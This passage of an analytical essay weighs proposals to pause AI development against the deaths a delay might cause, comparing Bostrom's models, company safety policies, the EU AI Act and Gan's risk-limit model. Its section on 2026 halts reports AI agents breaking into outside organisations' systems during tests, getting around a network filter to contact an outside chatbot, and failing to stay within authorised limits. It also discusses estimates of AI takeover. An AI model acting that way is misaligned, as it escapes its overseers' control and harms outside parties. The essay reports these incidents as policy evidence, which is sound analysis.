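A pause could also fail for political reasons, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or hardware might keep improving so that progress becomes explosive when the pause ends. He thinks a leading developer would avoid many of these problems if it spent its head start on safety work and resumed when a competitor caught up. He puts current leads at a few months, so such a pause would be short. These limits don't change how much risk people should accept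 in principle, but they reduce the share of the risk that a halt would remove in practice.

### Killing 97 per cent to save 3 per cent

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader, citing this footnote, imagined a technology that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so people should accept the technology under the now-or-never calculation. Almost everyone would find this horrifying. Yet the gamble that Bostrom considers seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because if it fails, nobody is left to rebuild.

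Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He went on to more complicated models because the calculation leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose their value. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are the same. A lottery would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

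His first reply is right, but it means nobody should quote the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable level of risk. The reader also pointed out that launching at high risk can still be optimal in the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, it is still 32 per cent at the best launch date in the basic timing model. The second reply depends on the disputed distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and it helps a government that permits a launch more than the developers who carry it out.

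The same reader also tested how the results change if people care a little about future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for their sake could wait about 20 years instead of nine. That would cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

### Consent and the claims of people alive now

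In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They may also want their grandchildren to have children, or humanity to continue. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that a person-affecting view favours hurrying.

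Bostrom states in the title that the paper is about existing people, and he adds that it does not support any particular policy. In answer to similar criticism, he said that he does not think the view that only existing people matter is correct by itself, but that it may be part of a more complete morality. Philosophers often work out what follows from a single theory, and his papers on the distant future did the same for views that count future people. But existing people can also care about those who come after them, as Häggström does. Bostrom's models mostly count what happens to people rather than everything they want, so even someone who thinks that only the living matter could reject his results.

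Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree. A vote would give some evidence of how people weigh the deaths from a delay against the risk from AI. It would not settle whether the majority may impose a risk of death on everyone else, and people who would die during the delay could object to a halt on the same grounds.

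Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argues for giving priority to people alive now. He says the usual case for a pause treats human extinction as so terrible that it justifies almost any delay, however many living people die as a result. He does not think preserving the human species matters more than other moral aims, and he thinks AI systems might lead valuable lives too. He also doubts that people would use the extra time well, and fears that enforcing a pause would require intrusive controls over society.

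Barnett is right that a pause could lead to deaths on a scale that its supporters should not ignore. But his estimate that delaying major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to about a billion early deaths is probably too high. At the present rate, 620 million people will die of all causes in the next ten years, and AI could not prevent all of those deaths from the first day. Even if it could, a ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 8 per cent of the people alive today. Counting only those people, the pause would prevent more deaths than it led to if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths, a reduction of 2 points would be enough.

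## The evidence required by AI pause proposals, company policies and laws

Bostrom calculates the best delay from an assumed risk and an assumed rate of progress on safety. Governments and AI companies know neither figure, and new systems can quickly make evidence out of date. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

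The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

The dilemma is much milder for some measures than for others. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a government that made developers report accidents has wasted some of their time, but one that banned their systems may have let people die for lack of treatments. Winter and Bullock (2026) therefore argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, but build the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This should make waiting safer, as long as clear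 evidence arrives before a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues mention two partial solutions. A government or company can decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which measures, or developers can be required to show that a system is safe before they release it. Existing proposals and policies use both, but differ greatly in how much evidence they require and who must provide it.

### Bans that last until development is safe

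The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in late 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

Under this standard, the people who want to build superintelligence carry the whole burden of proof, so nobody has to show that it is dangerous. The standard of proof is high but undefined. If "broad consensus" means that nine in ten researchers agree, just over a tenth of researchers could keep the ban in force. Deaths that the ban might cause could affect the decision only through public opinion, since people waiting for a cure might press to end the ban.

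The signatories can reply that a ban on superintelligence would lead to few deaths because developers could still build other AI tools. The statement's preamble acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, adds that they could help solve the world's most pressing problems. The reply is good if narrower systems can deliver most of the cures, but much weaker if only superintelligence can.

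Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how such a ban could work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and has to approve and monitor any others above 10²². The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. To make cheating difficult, it would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored building. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

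The limit is below the scale of some models already in use in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Ignorance of the danger therefore counts as a reason to halt, as it did for natalizumab once the drug was off the market.

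The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. They accept that the halt "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and think racing towards superintelligence is riskier than the agreement.

Whether a 10 per cent risk justifies a 20-year halt depends on what AI would have achieved in that time. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people will die in the next 20 years. If stronger AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 1.5 per cent of the people now alive would die because of the halt. For the halt to save more people than that, it would have to remove more than 1.5 of the ten percentage points of risk. If AI would have prevented half of the deaths, the halt would have to remove nearly eight of the ten points.

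### Halts that depend on tests and official findings

AI companies have generally preferred to promise a halt only if tests reveal a dangerous capability. A discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the usual formula: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". Under this formula, the company delays the model if Y is not ready. For example, X might be the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and Y might be a filter that reliably blocks such help.

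This standard requires much less than proof of harm, because nobody has to show that a criminal has used the model or intends to. The evidence required does not rise with the model's benefits, but the company can end the halt by installing the safeguards, so the loss from halting may be small.

Anthropic used to have a policy of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

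The company gave up this promise in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The delay lasts until Anthropic has "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, until its own precautions are at least as good.

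Anthropic explains the change as a response to competition. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Under the formula for the halting threshold, a company's halt is harder to justify when it stops alone, because it removes only a small share of the risk. That argument is reasonable, but the size of the share is a factual question, since a leading company's pause could also slow its rivals, if they learn from its models, or persuade them to pause too.

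Under the new policy, the commitment to delay depends on evidence about competitors as well as evidence of danger. The first rule does not require Anthropic to stop if a rival may be close behind, however alarming Anthropic's own test results are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply, so missing evidence will usually leave it free to continue. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the change, says people were wrong to see the old version as "binding ourselves to the mast", because the company could always revise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix on competitors.

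Anthropic does consider the benefits that would be lost by halting. In regular risk reports, it has to explain whether it believes that the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and another senior employee make the decision, and the company they lead gains from going ahead. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals would create the risk anyway, its board and an independent trust must also approve. Outside experts have to review some of the reports, but they cannot overrule the company.

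Most companies have promised even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing, and it was unclear who could make the final decision. The scores cover only written policies and don't measure how the companies behave.

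Several companies also judged their risks against those of their competitors. If three companies each go ahead because the other two would do so anyway, they may together create a risk that none of them would have accepted alone.

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials carry more of the burden of proof. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Article 93 lets the European Commission request further safeguards if its evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Commission may also ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

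The word "substantiated" rules out pure conjecture, as the court did in Pfizer's case, but the Commission does not have to wait for harm. It needs a serious and substantiated concern only when it requests safeguards. For a withdrawal, it has to show that the step is "necessary and appropriate". A court could read this as requiring officials to consider what users would lose, as they should have done for fipronil. Article 93 covers models on the European market, so the Commission could not use it to stop a company elsewhere from training a new one.

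The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a limit on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate this risk. The government would average their estimates and enforce a limit, for example "less than 1% existential risk per month". A company above the limit could slow down, withdraw a model or improve its safeguards.

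| Standard | What triggers a halt | Who bears the burden of proof | What ends the halt | Whether the cost of halting counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Any attempt to develop superintelligence | People who want to build it | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Only through public opinion |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or dangerous research | People who want to resume | Development without catastrophic risk, perhaps after decades | Yes, but they think the danger outweighs it |
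| Pause triggered by capability tests | A dangerous capability without the required safeguards | The company, which must test its models and show that its safeguards work | The safeguards are ready | Not once the capability appears |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | A highly capable model and a clear lead, without a strong safety argument; or competitors with better precautions | The company must argue for safety, but only if the evidence about competitors is clear | A strong argument, matching precautions or the loss of its lead | Yes, in its risk reports |
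| AI Futures Project | An estimated risk above the limit, such as 1% a month | Independent assessors estimate the risk | The estimate falls below the limit | Mainly the danger of losing the lead to China |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A serious and substantiated concern, or a breach of other duties | Mainly the Commission | The developer fixes the problem or makes binding commitments | Perhaps, through "necessary and appropriate" |

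### Whether to set a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project derives the 1 per cent limit from an example. It supposes that AI would have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly taking over if developed at full speed, and that American regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent without letting China take the lead. Dividing the 40 per cent among three companies gives each a risk of roughly 1 per cent per month. The group calls this risk "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

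The proposed limit of 1 per cent is high even if we care only about people alive today. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A month's delay could lead to at most about 5 million deaths, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world. If a month's halt removed that month's risk for good, halting would be better whenever the risk was above about 0.06 per cent. The proposed limit is about 15 times higher because it is based on the level of risk the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, not on how much risk the benefits would justify.

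A monthly limit also allows the total risk to keep growing. If three companies each created a risk of 1 per cent a month, the total risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months and 60 per cent in 30. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would prevent this.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) for stating how much risk is too much. A company that sets only capability thresholds has already made some judgement about acceptable risk, but outsiders cannot see it. An explicit risk threshold gives the company a principled basis for its decisions and lets others challenge the threshold. But they accept that risk is much harder to measure than capability, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help choose them. They also think that governments have more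 right than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object that forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases or a well-tested theory, but have neither for human extinction by AI and so rely on personal judgement. In one forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. That record does not show whose estimate is right, because a forecaster who always says 1 per cent when the true chance is 0.01 per cent loses very little accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on figures that others can reasonably reject.

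Their objection is a serious problem for the 1 per cent limit. If the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk, each of three companies creates an average risk of about 2.6 per cent a month, well above the limit. An assessor who put the total risk at 5 per cent would get an average of about 0.1 per cent a month, well below it. The choice of assessors could therefore decide whether a company has to stop. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and notes that an existing outside review of AI companies' risks gives no probabilities.

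However, a government that refuses to use such estimates must still choose between halting and continuing, and either choice implies a view of the risk. It can partly avoid the problem with rules that are easier to check. The same group suggests making companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, or banning them from using any model less than nine months old for AI research. An auditor could enforce these rules without estimating the chance of extinction, though someone would still need a reason to choose 25 per cent rather than 5. For the same reason, the compromise from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung only partly solves the problem. An explicit risk estimate is more useful for setting a capability threshold than as the only trigger for a halt.

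### What made companies stop in 2026

The AI companies that halted work in 2026 did so mainly after their models did something they were not supposed to. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

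On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. According to Reuters, it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI did this without having shown that the model was dangerous, so the burden was on showing that it was safe. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, but it responded with more safeguards rather than a long delay. Two days later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access to its hacking abilities.

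Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference [running a finished model] with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month,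 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These incidents are very strong evidence that the companies could not always contain their models. They are weaker evidence that the models could cause a global catastrophe, because a model that can get past a filter may be far from able to overpower humanity. But weak evidence can be enough for a short halt. Even if AI would eventually prevent every death, a two-week delay would cause at most about 2.4 million additional deaths. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by as little as 0.03 percentage points. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did even less harm, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement.

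The companies justified these halts by citing security and control, not by weighing the benefits they would delay. Such a comparison would probably not have changed a decision to stop for a few weeks, but it would matter much more if they stopped for years. Amodei, who made the comparison publicly, still opposed a general pause after all these halts.

### Gan's model of a risk limit and a deadline

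A government that fears both AI and foreign competitors may want to promise to keep the risk low and the delay short. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. His example uses the AI Futures Project's figures for the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries the same 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The government limits the risk from each of three companies to about 1.6 per cent a month and allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late.

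In the model, safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later system:

monthly risk = (danger of running the current model + danger of making it stronger) × e^(−S)

Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would by itself be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the model assumes, even 30 months are not enough, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

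Gan then describes a plan that can keep them. For the first year, the laboratory does only safety research. It then follows its original schedule for developing AI, one year late. Because the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, development takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the assumption | What the government can promise | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
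|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | Not both the limit and the deadline | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Both, if all spare computing power goes to safety | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | Both, with the same plan | 2% | 13% |
| 100% | Both, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

Reducing the risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent seems well worth the loss of 13 per cent of five years' services. However, almost all of the loss comes at the beginning, because customers get no services for 30 months. If doctors were already relying on the company's models, many people could die as a result. Gan measures the value of services to customers and does not convert it into lives, so the 13 per cent is not a full estimate of the harm that a halt would prolong.

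The model also assumes that laboratories obey the rules, that computing power keeps growing during a halt and that the danger ends when the final system arrives. It represents the foreign rival only by the one-year deadline. Its figures are judgements, not measurements, and many people would put the risk far below 75 per cent. But if the limit fell in the same proportion, a lower estimate would not change how productive safety research has to be.

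### Why the productivity of safety research is the missing evidence

Gan has no measurement of how much safety research reduces the risk, so he works backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. He treats that regulation as a one-year pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have this effect, so his answer depends on the guess.

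Amodei thinks safety researchers achieve much more now than a few years ago because they have today's models to work with. This is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement. A laboratory could get some evidence by hiding known faults in its models and measuring how much better its researchers become at finding them. People would still have to judge how much that improvement reduces the danger from real faults.

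They would also need to know whether the methods still worked on stronger AI systems. If half of the safety knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the plan to do a year of research first would work only if research were more productive than assumed in the model. A government that had relied on the original figure would then break its promise to keep the risk below the limit.

In Gan's model, some ways of slowing AI would increase the risk if safety research achieved nothing, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. In that case, limiting AI research to a small share of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, and banning the use of recent models for AI research would raise it by about 17. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to justify a slowdown.

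### Rivals that catch up and pauses that do not end

Amodei thinks slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two to make models safe, understand how they work and test them. If safety research is anywhere near as productive as Gan assumes, this could prevent far more deaths than the delay would cause. An extra year would cause at most 62 million deaths, or 0.8 per cent of the people now alive, and in the example, the AI Futures Project expects about a year to cut the risk by 35 percentage points.

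It is less clear that the United States could delay for two years on its own. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. It thought China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Scher and colleagues had estimated that an American pause would gain around six months. If either estimate is right, a two-year delay would require China to slow down too. Amodei also calls for international cooperation, so his case does not depend on the United States acting alone.

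Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 12 per cent if the United States stayed ahead, but raise it to 25 per cent if a less careful rival took the lead. The pause would lower the risk on average if the chance of losing the lead were below about 62 per cent. If the delay also led to 62 million deaths, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as that chance was below about 55 per cent. To decide whether to pause, the government would need evidence about the rival's progress as well as the danger of AI.

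The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could slow AI development and speed up again if China came too close. The danger from rivals would then be a reason to limit the length of a pause, not to refuse one. This depends on the government noticing in time that the country's lead is disappearing. A pause might protect that lead if companies used it to improve their security, since China could otherwise steal the most advanced models soon after they were finished.

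An international agreement could last much longer, but it would be more likely to become permanent. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10 per cent chance of lasting 30 years instead. Its average length is then 3.9 years. If AI would have prevented a quarter of all deaths, the expected loss rises from about 16 million lives to 60 million. To offset this loss, the pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.2. A large reduction in risk would still outweigh the increase in expected deaths.

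This objection applies most strongly to the two bans in the table, because they have no end date and people may never agree that superintelligence is safe. It would help to have the halt expire on a set date unless governments renew it, or to use an adaptive speed limit that rises when the evidence improves. The agreement would also need a plan for what happens when it ends. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could use the chips accumulated during a long halt to develop AI very quickly afterward.

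Opponents of a pause often fear both that rivals will ignore it and that it will never end. Each fear can be reasonable, but they usually apply to different proposals. A national pause will probably not last for decades if other countries are racing ahead, and a worldwide ban could last that long only if governments stopped nearly everyone from racing.

People also disagree about when to use the time. In August 2026, some members of the AI Futures Project thought it would clearly be good to start slowing AI sharply right away, while others thought the effect would be neutral or only slightly good. All were confident it would be good to start around when AI fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for that ranged from 2027 to 2030.

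Gan finds that, on his main assumptions, a one-year pause is most useful at the start of that stage, where it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, it is best to wait about nine months, but pausing at the start instead would only raise the risk from 27 to 30 per cent. Pausing too late is a much worse mistake than pausing too early, because in the model three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months before AI surpasses the top experts. A pause that begins in the final month can even increase the risk, because people spend it with a system that is already very dangerous.
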